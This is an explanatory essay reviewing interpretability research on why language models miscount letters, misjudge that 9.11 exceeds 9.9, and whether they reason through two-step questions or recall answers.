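These studies give carrying the least support of the popular accounts. If GPT-J carried digits but sometimes failed to add the carried 1, answers that are 10 too low should be especially common when the last digits add up to 10 or more. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that they were not. However, both they and Nikankin and colleagues examined addition only inside models that read a number such as 93 as a single token. Gemma-2-9B reads each digit separately, so it has to write the tens digit of a total before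 the units digit. To get the tens digit right, it must already have worked out whether the units will carry. *Addition in Four Movements* cites two studies that report carrying inside models with 7 billion parameters. Whether a chatbot carries digits may therefore depend on how it splits numbers into tokens.

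## Why models miscounted the letters in strawberry

Tokens are also the usual explanation for chatbots' best-known mistake. In 2024 people began asking chatbots how many r's there are in "strawberry". The answer is three, but even the largest models kept answering two, as Rabe, Clymo and Dong (2026) recall in *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling*. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and many others wrote posts blaming tokenisation. They argued that a model receives tokens, not letters, so its input doesn't contain the letters it is supposed to count.

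### How the word reaches the model

GPT-4 splits "strawberry" differently depending on capitals and on whatever comes just before the word. These are three of the variants that Rabe and colleagues list, with the number of r's in each token:

| Text | Tokens | r's |
|---|---|---|
| strawberry | str · aw · berry | 1 + 0 + 2 |
| (Strawberry | (Str · aw · berry | 1 + 0 + 2 |
| 'STRAWBERRY | 'S · TR · AW · B · ERRY | 0 + 1 + 0 + 0 + 2 |

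The network receives each token as an identifying number, and the number for "berry" doesn't indicate that the token contains two r's. The variants of "strawberry" involve 22 different tokens in all, and "apple" has 11 entries in GPT-4's vocabulary, so a model has to learn the same spelling many times.

People have used these facts to support the strong claim that the model has no information about letters, so it can only answer correctly by guessing or by having memorised a fact about that word. A weaker claim is that the model can have this information, but only if it learns each token's spelling from its training text.

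The weak claim is plainly true of ordinary models, but the strong one was already doubtful before the strawberry question became popular. In a 2022 study cited in *CHARBENCH* (Uzan and Pinter, 2026), Kaushal and Mahowald probed the vectors of individual tokens and found information about the tokens' letters. They attributed this to the many ways related words break into tokens. A model that processes the same word in capitals, with a typo or after a bracket gets indirect evidence about how the word's tokens are spelled.

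### Adding up letters that the model can't see

Tokens don't make counting impossible even in principle. Boman (2026), in *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference*, gives a short proof. If a text consists of tokens $z_1, \dots, z_n$ joined end to end, the number of times a letter $a$ occurs in it is

$$\#_a(z_1 z_2 \cdots z_n) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \#_a(z_i).$$

Each r in "strawberry" falls inside exactly one token, so the counts for the tokens add up to the count for the word. A vocabulary is finite, so a network could store how many r's each token contains and add the numbers for "str" (1), "aw" (0) and "berry" (2). It would not need to store where in each token the r's are.

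The proof concerns what a network could represent, not what training produces. Boman proposes experiments to test the latter, such as feeding a model the same word split in different ways, but reports no results. The proof does rule out the argument that a model must miscount because it reads tokens. A model can still miscount if it hasn't learned how many of each letter its tokens contain, or if it doesn't add up those numbers when asked.

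### Tests of the explanation from outside

Xu and Ma (2024), in *LLM The Genius Paradox*, asked nine models to count a letter in each of 500 English words. GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model at the time, got 82.4 per cent right, and eight open models got between 27.2 and 60.8 per cent. The researchers then gave the models each word as a series of single-letter tokens. Accuracy stayed about the same or fell, although it should have risen sharply if the only problem had been that tokens hide the letters.

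Xu and Ma go too far in concluding that tokenisation is not the cause. Training data seldom contains whole words split into single-letter tokens, so splitting them this way may have created a new difficulty while removing the old one. Uzan and Pinter raise a similar objection to experiments that put spaces or dashes between the letters. Still, the result suggests that these models would have struggled to count even with direct access to each letter.

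Another of their results counts more against the strong claim. When GPT-4o reasoned in writing before it answered, its accuracy approached 100 per cent. It had no outside help, so its knowledge of how those words are spelled must have come from its weights. Writing also changes the task, because spelling a word out turns its letters into tokens that the model can read on later forward passes.

Uzan and Pinter looked at which unaltered words models got wrong. They drew 175,000 strings of 4 to 10 characters from ordinary text and tested seven models, including GPT-4o and the open DeepSeek-V3. The models counted a given letter correctly 77.3 per cent of the time on average. They were much worse at giving a letter's position, getting its first occurrence right 43.6 per cent of the time and its last 32.4 per cent.

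The table gives the average correlation between a right answer and each of several properties of the question. A negative number means models did worse as the property increased.

| Property | Counting a letter | Finding its first position |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tokens in the word | −0.05 | 0.00 |
| Length of the word | −0.21 | −0.19 |
| Size of the correct answer | −0.31 | −0.31 |
| Length of the token containing the letter | – | −0.23 |

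The number of tokens in a word made almost no difference to how well models counted its letters, but this is little evidence against the tokenisation explanation, because the letters are just as hidden in one token as in three. If the weak claim is right, accuracy should depend on how well the model has learned the spelling of those particular tokens, and the number of tokens is a poor measure of that. The results for questions about a letter's position fit the explanation better. For GPT-4o, the best model in the test, the property most closely related to mistakes about position was the length of the token containing the letter, and a longer token has more places where the letter could be.

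The size of the correct answer may affect accuracy for a simpler reason. The models tended to count too low, which is also the error in answering "two" for the r's in "strawberry". A model that tends to give low counts will do well whenever the letter occurs once, as it often does in a short word. The benchmark didn't balance the answers, so 77.3 per cent may overstate how well the models count.

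Rabe and colleagues tested how much tokenisation matters by training pairs of small models on the same text in the same order. In one model of each pair, they added a compact code for each token's spelling to its vector. In the pair with about 800 million parameters, the ordinary model answered 12.6 per cent of letter-counting questions correctly, and the model with spelling codes answered 27.4 per cent correctly. Asked about "strawberry", the ordinary model answered 2 and the other answered 3. Missing spelling information was part of the problem for models of this size, but it can't have been all of it, since the model with spelling codes still got nearly three-quarters of the questions wrong.

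### Letter counts that a probe can read

The main study of what happens inside a model when it counts letters is *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, by Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026). They examined twelve open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters from the Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Llama 3 families. Half were base models, and half had been trained further to follow instructions. A typical prompt was "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is", and the model had to give the answer as its next token. The correct answers were split evenly among 1, 2 and 3.

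The base models did about as well as random guessing among the three possible answers. Qwen and Gemma models nearly always answered "1", while Llama models spread their answers almost evenly whatever the word was. Larger models did no better, and instruction training mostly led models to alternate between "1" and "2". Their answers alone would have suggested that these models had no information about which letters were in the word.

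Datta and colleagues trained a separate linear probe for each letter and layer to predict how often the letter occurs. They kept the words and tokens used for testing out of the training set, so that a probe couldn't simply memorise them. The results for Qwen2.5-3B depended on where the probe read the activity:

- At individual tokens, probes were right more than 90 per cent of the time in the early layers.
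- At the last token of the word, where the probe had to recover the total for the whole word, they were reliably above 80 per cent.
- At the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, they stayed below 80 per cent.

The correct count was also readable on questions that the model got wrong. This refutes the strong claim for these models. The exact figures warrant some caution because the researchers didn't train a second set of probes on random labels, and a split by exact token may still put "apple" in the training set and "Apple" in the test set. But near-duplicates are unlikely to explain accuracy this high across most of the alphabet.

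It is less clear that the models "compute the correct answer internally", as the study claims. The probes show that the models encode the spelling, but training a probe to count r's fixes in advance which letter to look for. The model itself has to identify that letter from the question, find the matching information among everything it encodes about the word, and turn the result into a numeral.

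### Whether late layers suppress the right answer

If the information is there, the error must arise later. Datta and colleagues used the logit lens to track the gap between the probabilities of the model's wrong answer and the right one. In Qwen2.5-3B, the gap widened most near the end of the network. The final layer's attention heads added about 9 percentage points, its MLP 8, and the previous layer's MLP 4. In Llama-3.2-3B, the effect was smaller and came almost entirely from the final MLP. The researchers call these components "negative circuits" that suppress the right answer.

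The evidence for suppression is weaker than the evidence for encoding. The logit-lens averages cover only about 100 questions, all of which the model got wrong. On such questions the wrong answer must end with a higher logit than the right one, and models tend to settle on a numeral late, so some late layer was bound to widen the gap between the two. A final MLP that promotes "1" as a default would produce the same curve without suppressing the right answer.

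Their patching experiments don't settle the matter. The researchers copied activity from a prompt such as "The number of a's in apple is" into a run where the word was "ada" or the letter was "p". The results showed that, from the middle layers onwards, information moved from the word and the letter towards the end of the prompt, in small amounts through many attention heads. No single head clearly carried the count. Patching one late head in Qwen2.5-3B made the right answer less likely, which is consistent with suppression. But the researchers used only pairs in which the model favoured the right answer on the original prompt, so the experiment provides little evidence about why it fails on others.

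The study doesn't report the obvious test, which would be to ablate the supposedly suppressive parts and see whether right answers appear. The researchers also didn't alter the directions that their probes read to check whether the model's answer changed accordingly. They showed that the model encodes letter counts and that activity from the word affects the answer, but not that the model uses the counts the probes decoded.

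Researchers have run some of the missing tests on a related task, counting whole words or items. Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, gave models a list with "apple" repeated ten times. Llama-3.2-1B always answered 8, although a probe could read the right number from nearly every layer. The logit lens traced the 8 to a single late MLP, and setting that MLP's output to zero changed the answer, so the MLP helps cause the error. The probe result is harder to interpret, because a longer list also makes a longer prompt, and the probe may have detected the prompt's length instead of the count.

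Interfering with a late MLP doesn't reliably correct a model's count, however. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues, 2026) studied models that often gave an even number for lists of odd length. Reversing the output of one late MLP at half strength corrected 20 to 25 per cent of these errors in two Qwen models, but only 5.5 per cent in Gemma 2 27B, which made the same kind of mistake. In a wider test on the larger Qwen model, the change fixed 84 answers and broke 182. If the MLP were mainly suppressing correct counts, the change should have fixed more answers than it broke.

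Another possibility is that the count never reaches the output in a usable form. *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (Garcia, 2026) found that the direction encoding a count in Qwen3-8B is almost perpendicular to the directions that raise the scores of digits. This is less surprising given that two random directions in such a large space would also be almost perpendicular. Retraining a small set of attention weights raised accuracy on counting items from 7 per cent to about 96 per cent. For letters, the logit lens showed the right digit rising from roughly 32,000th place in the vocabulary to 16th. These results are consistent with the model having the count but failing to pass it to the output, though the retraining may also have taught the model to count.

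The best evidence that a model uses an internal count comes from *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), which tested six open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. Shifting the encoded count by one item moved the answer by 0.2 to 0.5 in three of the models, while random shifts of the same size did little. Shifting the count didn't move the answer in the other three. An encoded count can therefore affect the answer in some models when they count items, but it is still unknown whether this holds for letters.

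### A character count that Claude does use

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) gives much better evidence of a model using a character count. It is the Anthropic study of line breaks that Astral Codex Ten cites. Much of the text that models train on, such as old emails and source code, has lines of limited width, so a model has to track the length of a line even though tokens aren't labeled with their lengths.

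In one example, lines can be at most 50 characters wide, the current line has 42, and the next word is "aluminum." Adding the word with its space and full stop would take ten more characters and bring the line to 52, so Claude 3.5 Haiku starts a new line.

The model has learned the length of each token, encodes it in the token's vector, and uses these lengths to count characters. Attention heads in the first layer estimate the number of characters since the last line break by assuming about four per token, and they correct the estimate when the tokens are unusually long or short. Heads in the next layer refine it. This is close to the method in Boman's proof, which stores counts and adds them, except that the model produces an estimate rather than an exact total.

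Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's activity for each count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages lie along a twisting curve, almost entirely within six dimensions. As with the numbers in GPT-J, a straight line would have been too imprecise unless the vectors for the largest counts were extremely long. The curve keeps neighbouring counts distinct without long vectors because it bends through several dimensions.

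The curve also makes it easy to compare the count with the width of the line. The model stores the width on a second curve, at the newline token that ended the previous line. An attention head compares the two through a score of the form

$$s(i, k) = (W_Q\, c_i) \cdot (W_K\, w_k),$$

where $c_i$ is the vector for $i$ characters so far, $w_k$ is the vector for a line $k$ characters wide, and $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the head's own matrices. These matrices rotate the curves so that the score is highest when $k$ is slightly larger than $i$. The head then attends strongly to the newline, which signals that the line is almost full. A single head gives similar outputs for 5 and for 17 remaining characters, so the model combines several heads that respond at different distances. Later layers compare the space that remains with the length of the word the model is about to write.

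The researchers then removed the six-dimensional part of the activity that holds the count, which hurt the model's predictions mainly where the next token was a line break. Replacing the count in the "aluminum" example with the average activity for a different count changed whether the model broke the line. They also inserted the characters "@@", which mark positions in records of code changes. Some of the counting heads attended to these characters as though a line had started there, and the model became much less likely to break the line in the right place.

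So the popular claim that a model can't count characters because it reads tokens is wrong about Claude 3.5 Haiku. But this study tested counting all characters, and a model could encode that "berry" has five letters without encoding that two are r's. More practice during training may explain why models are so much better at counting all characters than at counting one particular letter. Line breaks are everywhere in training text, while few people had reason to write down how many r's a word contains before 2024.

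### The question after it became famous

By November 2025, leading models answered the original question correctly, but Rabe and colleagues could still get wrong answers from ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini by making small changes to it. Gemini failed when they misspelled "strawberry" with an extra r and added a parenthesis, and made-up words also caused errors. They chose these examples from a handful of attempts, so the results can't be used to estimate an error rate. Newer models have since replaced all three, so the examples don't show how well models do in late 2026.

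In January 2026 Rabe and colleagues also collected answers which they took as evidence that developers had trained recent models on the strawberry question. Even without deliberate training, the question and its answer will appear in later training text because so many people have discussed them online. A model can then output "three" without counting, so the original question no longer tests whether it can count letters. Misspellings are a better test, because a model that has only memorised the answer for "strawberry" will probably still output "three" when the word has four r's. Invented words are better still, because no one has published the answer and the model has to work from the spelling of the tokens.

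## Why models said 9.11 is larger than 9.9

In July 2024 several leading chatbots, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a model from Mistral, said that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. The question came from a Chinese television singing contest, in which Sun Nan won 13.8 per cent of the online vote and Chanté Moore 13.11 per cent. Some viewers joked that Moore's share was larger, and a commenter suggested asking AI. Two Chinese chatbots got the comparison wrong, according to The Star's *Maths test stumps AI models* (2024). Bill Yuchen Lin of the Allen Institute and Riley Goodside of Scale AI then drew attention to the problem on X.

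### Versions, dates, verses and tokens

Most guesses at the time were that the model had read the numbers as labels in a sequence. Version 9.11 of a program is newer than version 9.9, and section 9.11 of a book comes after section 9.9. Liang (2025), in *9.9 vs 9.11*, adds the example of Bible chapter and verse numbers. The other common guess was that the error came from how models split text into tokens. Many models read 9.11 as "9", "." and "11", and 11 is larger than 9. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026), a review, still presents this as the cause.

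These guesses all explain the original error, so other questions are needed to tell them apart:

| Guess | Why 9.11 wins | Where the error should fade |
|---|---|---|
| Software versions | 9.11 is the later release | When the question is about prices or weights |
| Dates | 11 September follows 9 September | For impossible dates, such as 9.45 and 9.5 |
| Bible verses | Verse 11 follows verse 9 | For chapters that don't exist, such as 312.11 and 312.9 |
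| Tokens alone | 11 is larger than 9 | Only when the digits after the point change |

Users soon found that changing the prompt could correct the answer. ChatGPT and the Chinese chatbot Kimi corrected their answers when users added "in terms of numerical value", according to TechNode's *large language models are rubbish at elementary level math* (2024). Goodside found that the mistake appeared when the two numbers came before the question and disappeared when they came after it, as Volkov recounts in *Large Language Models Fail Basic Math*. The numbers break into the same tokens either way, so tokenization can't be the whole explanation, though it may make the misreading easier.

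Nearly all the models that failed could correctly compare the numbers when 9.9 was written as 9.90, according to a Chinese blog post, *xAI的Grok-3摸到的是“模型”边界吗?* (2025). But success with this popular fix doesn't show that a model compared the numbers as decimals. Because 90 is larger than 11, a model that compares the last tokens or reads the numbers as software versions would also get the right answer.

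Models may also treat numbers partly as strings of digits. *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (2025) tested this by asking models which of two test tubes was closer to a required concentration. If the target is 785 parts per million, 791 is much closer than 685, but 685 shares more digits with it. With three-digit numbers, Llama-3.1-8B chose the tube with more shared digits 36.86 per cent of the time, and GPT-4o only 0.02 per cent. GPT-4o was one of the models that chose 9.11, so a general habit of reading numbers as strings doesn't explain its error.

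A rough estimate of each number's size would not have helped much either. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) trained probes to estimate the size of each number from a model's activity. When two numbers differed by less than about 15 per cent, comparing the estimates was no better than guessing, and 9.9 is only 9 per cent larger than 9.11. A separate probe, trained to identify the larger number, was right more than 95 per cent of the time in the higher layers, but it also did worse on close pairs. A model may well represent which of 9.11 and 9.9 is larger, but the two are close enough to make the comparison hard.

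### The neurons for Bible verses and dates

In October 2024 the research organisation Transluce released Monitor, a tool that shows which neurons matter for a response by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It groups the neurons by topic and lets the user switch a group off. In *Monitor* (2024), Meng, Huang and colleagues report trying the tool on the question of whether 9.8 or 9.11 is bigger, which Llama got wrong. The groups they found included neurons for Bible verses and for dates.

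The names of these groups depend on labels that a language model wrote. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, labelled all 458,752 MLP neurons in the model. For each neuron, they collected the excerpts from chatbot conversations and web pages that activated it most strongly. A language model read 10 to 20 of these and proposed a description, and the researchers repeated this to get 25 candidates. A second model used each description alone to predict the neuron's activity on new excerpts. The researchers kept the description whose predictions correlated best with the real activity. The average correlation was 0.61, compared with 0.55 for descriptions written by people.

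This method works well for finding what activates a neuron most strongly, but a neuron may be only weakly active on the question about 9.8 and 9.11. Of the 25 excerpts used to score each description, 20 were among those that activated the neuron most strongly and only 5 were random. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the neurons with the most influence on a response are sometimes active at lower levels, which the description may not cover. For example, a neuron might respond strongly to "John 3:16" and weakly to any two numbers with a punctuation mark between them. Its description would be "Bible verses", even though its weak response might be what affects the comparison.

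When Meng and colleagues switched off the neurons for verses and dates, Llama became more accurate at comparing decimals like 9.11 and 9.9. They also switched off randomly chosen neurons, using three random seeds, to check whether switching off just any neurons would help.

Three random sets are a small sample for judging the Bible neurons. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) compared the damage from removing neurons tied to a concept with the damage from removing random sets of the same size. Removing most random sets did little, but a few happened to contain neurons the model depended on, and the spread kept growing as the researchers drew more sets. At the end of training, only 8 of the 16 concepts had neurons whose removal did more damage than removing any of the 320 random sets. Even if the Bible neurons were just another random set, they would have a one in four chance of having a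 larger effect than all three.

### A repair in layer 10

Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, found that the same error in the same model depended on the format of the prompt. Llama always chose 9.8 in a simple format ending in "Answer:", but always chose 9.11 when the question followed "Q:" and the prompt ended in "A:". The paper gives two error rates for the model's official chat template, 95 per cent in one place and 100 per cent in another.

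In layer 10, the extra text that marks the format took up more of the attention output in the failing formats (75.6 per cent) than in the working one (59.4 per cent). But changing this share from 40 to 60 per cent made no difference to the answer, so the correlation was misleading.

Sandoval then copied activity from the simple format into a run in the failing "Q:" format. Copying a whole layer produced gibberish. Copying only the output of attention in layer 10 made the model choose 9.8 every time, while doing the same in layer 9 or 11 did not work. Copying in the other direction brought the error back. These results are fairly strong evidence that something in layer 10 matters to the answer. However, the two prompts have different lengths, and Sandoval copied activity position by position up to the length of the shorter one. The activity copied into a position could therefore have come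 from a different word, which might by itself explain some of the gibberish.

The paper's main claim is about the 32 attention heads in layer 10. Sandoval reports that copying any 8 of the 16 even-numbered heads repaired the answer, but that copying only 7 never did and no combination of odd-numbered heads worked. He concludes that even heads compare numbers and odd heads do other work.

This would be a strange structure for a network, because the network adds up the outputs of all the heads in a layer, so their numbers are only labels. The paper's results are also inconsistent. One figure shows every even head repairing the error alone, but a table lists a success rate of zero for single heads. Sandoval says he tested every combination of even heads and every combination of odd heads, 50 times each. That would take more than six million runs, but elsewhere the paper reports a total of more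 than 3,000.

The large samples add little. Most of the experiments repeated one question at a setting where the software always picks the most likely token, so a thousand runs are hardly more informative than one. Different questions are a better test, and Sandoval tried five:

| Pair | Answer in the "Q:" format | Layer 10 repair |
|---|---|---|
| 9.8 and 9.11 | Wrong | Worked |
| 10.9 and 10.11 | Wrong | Failed |
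| 8.7 and 8.12 | Right | Not needed |
| 7.85 and 7.9 | Right | Not needed |
| 3.4 and 3.25 | Right | Not needed |

The text describes this as success on 80 per cent of pairs, but the error occurred in two pairs and the repair worked on one of them. The appendix also gives the "Q:" prompt, which fails, as its example of a format that works. Nobody appears to have published a replication. Until someone does, the error's dependence on prompt format is more believable than the role of the even-numbered attention heads.

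A model that compared the digits after the point as whole numbers should have got all five pairs wrong, but Llama failed only when one number ended in .11. In the OpenAI forum thread *GPt 4o mini is dummber than you can think*, a user noted that models seemed to compare pairs like X.22 and X.8 correctly. The date of the September 11 attacks could make 9.11 special, but it wouldn't explain 10.11 or the 13.11 from the singing contest. This is too little evidence to establish a pattern, but it counts against any explanation that predicts the same error for every pair.

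### Does a repair identify the cause?

If switching off the Bible neurons reliably improves Llama's answers, one explanation is that Llama was processing 9.11 as a Bible verse. Another is that the neurons respond to numbered sequences in general, and Bible verses happen to be the clearest examples in the training text. In that case, the neurons did contribute to the error, but "Bible neurons" is too narrow a name for them. A third is that the neurons had nothing to do with sequences, but Llama's preference between the two answers was so slight that removing them changed the result.

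The third explanation is easy to underestimate because the question has only two answers. If a model reliably chooses the wrong number, almost any disturbance that changes its choice will look like a fix. Even making it guess at random would raise its accuracy from zero to 50 per cent.

A letter-counting example has a similar problem. In a comment on *Introducing Transluce*, a user describes asking Llama how many r's are in "berry" and getting the answer zero. Monitor showed neurons for currency and Indian cities, apparently because "Rs" is short for rupees. After the user suppressed them, Llama correctly answered two. Suppressing the neurons may have stopped Llama from confusing the letters with the currency, or it may just have returned Llama to a default answer that happened to be right, since the models that Datta and colleagues tested tended to answer "1" or "2" whatever the word. Trying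 words with one or three r's would help show which explanation is correct.

The best test for decimals would use pairs whose order is the same whether they are read as decimals or as verses, such as 9.8 and 9.3. If switching the neurons off removes only the verse reading, Llama should still get these pairs right and should improve on 9.8 and 9.11. If it disrupts comparison more generally, some right answers should become wrong. If the verse reading causes the error, switching the neurons off should also make Llama worse at saying which of two real verses comes later, and activating them more strongly in a format where Llama answers correctly should bring the error back.

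Even a neuron group that passed these tests might have a poor label. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that split a model's activity into more readable features. The features' interpretability only weakly predicted how well they steered the model, with a rank correlation of about 0.3. The relationship disappeared when the researchers selected the features with the strongest effect on the next token. The study did not look at Llama's Bible neurons, but it is a reason not to treat a readable label and a strong effect as evidence for each other.

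The two repairs also don't establish a single explanation. Meng and colleagues changed neurons in the MLPs, while Sandoval changed the output of attention. Sandoval also steered eight neurons that were unusually active in the chat format, which never fixed the answer. He had chosen them because they responded to the format, not to verses or dates, so this doesn't refute the Transluce result. The format may affect which reading of the numbers the model uses, but neither study traced a path from attention in layer 10 to the Bible neurons. The internal evidence supports the general idea that Llama's error involved a competing reading of the prompt, but it doesn't show that the reading was biblical.

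### How newer models answer

The leading models of 2026 get the original question right. Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3 all answered correctly in Opper's *Is 9.11 bigger than 9.9?*, an undated poll of chatbots. In a larger poll by the same company, *Which number is larger?*, 41 models chose 9.9 and 7 chose 9.11. The seven were mostly small or older models and included Llama 3.1 8B, which both studies of model internals examined.

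As with "strawberry", a model may now answer the 9.11 question correctly from memory, so *Which one is larger?* (2025), a personal record of tests, used 3.11 and 3.9 instead. In August 2025, GPT-5 failed when it answered immediately. When it reasoned first, it said that 3.9 is the larger decimal but 3.11 is the later version of a program such as Python, and it asked which was meant. The tester concluded that the question was badly designed.

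Liang found that some models had come to treat numbers like these as decimals even when asked about software versions. In July 2025 every model he tested correctly answered "which is bigger: 9.9 or 9.11". When he asked which version was bigger, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly chose 9.9. Claude Sonnet 4 correctly chose 9.11 but explained its answer as though the numbers were decimals.

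## Whether models reason through two-step questions or recall the answer

Testers now vary the strawberry and 9.11 questions because a model may have memorised the original answers. Some critics suspect the same of almost everything a chatbot does. They say that models retrieve or recombine memorised text, and that apparent reasoning is only a match between the question and similar passages in the training data.

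The best-known version of this claim comes from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender and colleagues, which called language models "stochastic parrots". It described a model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, an essay on the dispute that followed, argues that the claim is false on some interpretations and valid on others, and that the confusion persists because nobody defined the claim clearly.

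Some people take the phrase to mean that a system trained on text can't understand what words refer to. Tracing a model's activity can't easily settle whether that is true. The phrase also suggests that the model goes straight from the words of a question to words that tend to follow them, without working out anything in between. It could do this even if it had never seen that exact question. This second claim is easier to test, because researchers can look for the steps in between.

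### Failures on altered problems

In 2024 Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published GSM-Symbolic, a test based on a popular set of school-level word problems. They turned 100 problems into templates so that they could change the names and numbers but keep the method the same. Most models became less accurate when the numbers changed. Accuracy fell further, by up to 65 per cent, when the researchers added a clause that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer. In a problem about counting kiwis, some models subtracted five because the text mentioned that five of the kiwis were smaller than average. The researchers suggested that models imitate reasoning steps from their training data.

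Critics replied that the strongest models lost little accuracy when only the names and numbers changed, and that chance could explain some of the smaller drops. The kiwi result is harder to dismiss. It shows that the models relied on a habit of using every number in the problem, which works for most school problems. But a pupil could pick up the same habit and still be able to reason.

*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), also from Apple, tested models that reason in writing before they answer. One of its puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs. Accuracy fell to zero once the puzzles were large enough, even when the prompt included a correct procedure. Alex Lawsen replied that some of the study's river-crossing puzzles had no solution, and that the largest towers needed more moves than the models had room to write (a tower of 15 disks takes 32,767).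 Models did much better when he asked for a program that would print the moves.

Limited room doesn't explain failures on towers of ten disks, which take 1,023 moves. But someone who understands the puzzle perfectly could still slip somewhere in a thousand moves, so these failures are weak evidence that the models were reciting. Success is just as hard to interpret because, as Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, accuracy alone can't show whether a correct answer came from memory or from reasoning.

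### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". A person would probably work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas. A model trained on enough similar sentences could instead link "Dallas" and "capital" directly to "Austin".

If the model recalls the answer in this way, features for Texas might still be active, because Dallas and Texas often occur together. But they would be a by-product, so changing them should not affect the answer. If the model instead identifies Texas first and uses it to find the capital, replacing those features with another state's should make the model answer with that state's capital.

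In the attribution graph, features for Dallas promoted features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" promoted a group of features that the researchers labelled "say a capital" because they make the model more likely to name a capital. The Texas and "say a capital" features together promoted "Austin".

Lindsey and colleagues suppressed these groups in the original model, one at a time. Suppressing the Dallas features made the Texas features less active but hardly changed "say a capital", and the model named the capitals of other states. Suppressing the features for "capital" weakened "say a capital" but left Texas largely unchanged. With "say a capital" suppressed, the model completed the sentence with something that wasn't a capital. The model therefore works out which state the question is about separately from what kind of answer it needs.

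A model that had memorised a link from Dallas to Austin would also lose the answer when its Dallas features were suppressed, so a better test is to replace the intermediate step, Texas, with another state. The researchers found features for California by analysing the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". In the original prompt, they then suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. Although the prompt still named Dallas, the model answered "Sacramento", which a memorised link from Dallas to Austin could not have produced. The researchers could also swap in some places that aren't US states, but these swaps needed a stronger intervention.

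The swap shows that Claude 3.5 Haiku can combine a state with a request for its capital, and that the Texas features feed into this step. The model may not normally rely on this route alone, since the graph also contains direct connections from the Dallas features to the Austin features, which bypass Texas. These connections might come from memorised sentences about the capital, or just from the many texts that mention both cities. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model reasons in two steps and uses a shortcut at the same time.

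A defender of the parrot claim could reply that the model is still only recalling, because it has memorised both that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas. This is partly a dispute over what "reasoning" means. Wang and colleagues define reasoning as deriving information by combining or transforming what is available, and they treat recall and reasoning as two ends of a scale. By that definition, the Dallas answer involves a small amount of reasoning. The Dallas example also refutes the more specific claim that nothing happens between the question and the answer.

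### Thousands of two-step questions

A year before the Dallas study, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues looked for the same kind of intermediate step on a much larger scale in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024). They gave three Llama 2 models 45,595 prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". The intermediate step, or bridge entity, in this example is Stevie Wonder.

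The researchers first tested whether the song title in the prompt led the model to represent Stevie Wonder internally. Using the logit lens at the end of the title, they compared the score for his name with its score in a prompt about another song, such as "Thriller". The score was higher for the right song about 70 per cent of the time. They then altered the model's activity to increase this score and checked whether the model's prediction moved closer to the one it gave for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". It did in 60 per cent of cases.

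Chance alone would give a pass rate of 50 per cent on each test and 25 per cent on both. The models passed both about 40 per cent of the time, which is modest evidence of two-step recall. Results varied widely between kinds of question. For up to 23 per cent of the 52 kinds, the models passed both tests on more than 80 per cent of the prompts. Larger models were better at identifying the bridge entity but no better at using it.

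### Reaching the bridge too late

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied questions for which a model could give both facts separately but failed to combine them. Their example is "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", for which the bridge entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. They discarded questions that a model could answer by a shortcut, such as when it still answered "Yoko Ono" after they left out either "Imagine" or "the performer of".

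To find out when each name appeared, the researchers used a method called Patchscopes, copying the model's internal activity into a second prompt that led the model to describe that activity in words. In questions that Llama 2 13B answered correctly, Lennon first appeared around layer 8 of 40, at the end of the song title. Ono appeared around layer 17, at the end of the prompt.

This order suggests how the process could fail. A forward pass goes through the layers only once, so if the model identifies Lennon too late, it may already have passed the layers that could look up his wife. Biran and colleagues tested this by back-patching, which copies activity from a later layer into an earlier one and lets the model continue from there. The layers in between then run again with Lennon already identified. In up to 66 per cent of the failures, back-patching produced the right answer for at least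 one choice of layers.

That figure is an upper limit on what back-patching can repair, because the researchers tried many combinations of layers and counted a success if any of them worked. The bridge entity appeared later on failed questions than on successful ones in four of the six models, but slightly earlier in the other two. Timing probably causes some of the failures, but it can't explain all of them.

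### Facts learned separately

Memorisation is hard to rule out when a question uses well-known facts, because somebody may have written the answer to the whole question online. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, avoided this problem by teaching models invented facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and Hay was born in a city called Showing. They then asked where Russ's spouse was born and required an immediate answer. The training also included worked two-step questions about 450 other sets of facts, to show the models what to do.

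Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o all learned the individual facts, and they could usually combine them when allowed to reason in writing. Without it, all four did no better than chance. Further experiments with Llama 3 8B showed that the result depended on how the model had met the two facts:

| Source of the two facts | Immediate answers |
|---|---|
| Both invented, in separate documents | Chance level |
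| Both invented, in the same document | Above chance |
| Both invented, supplied in the prompt | Above chance |
| First invented, second learned in original training | About 20% right |

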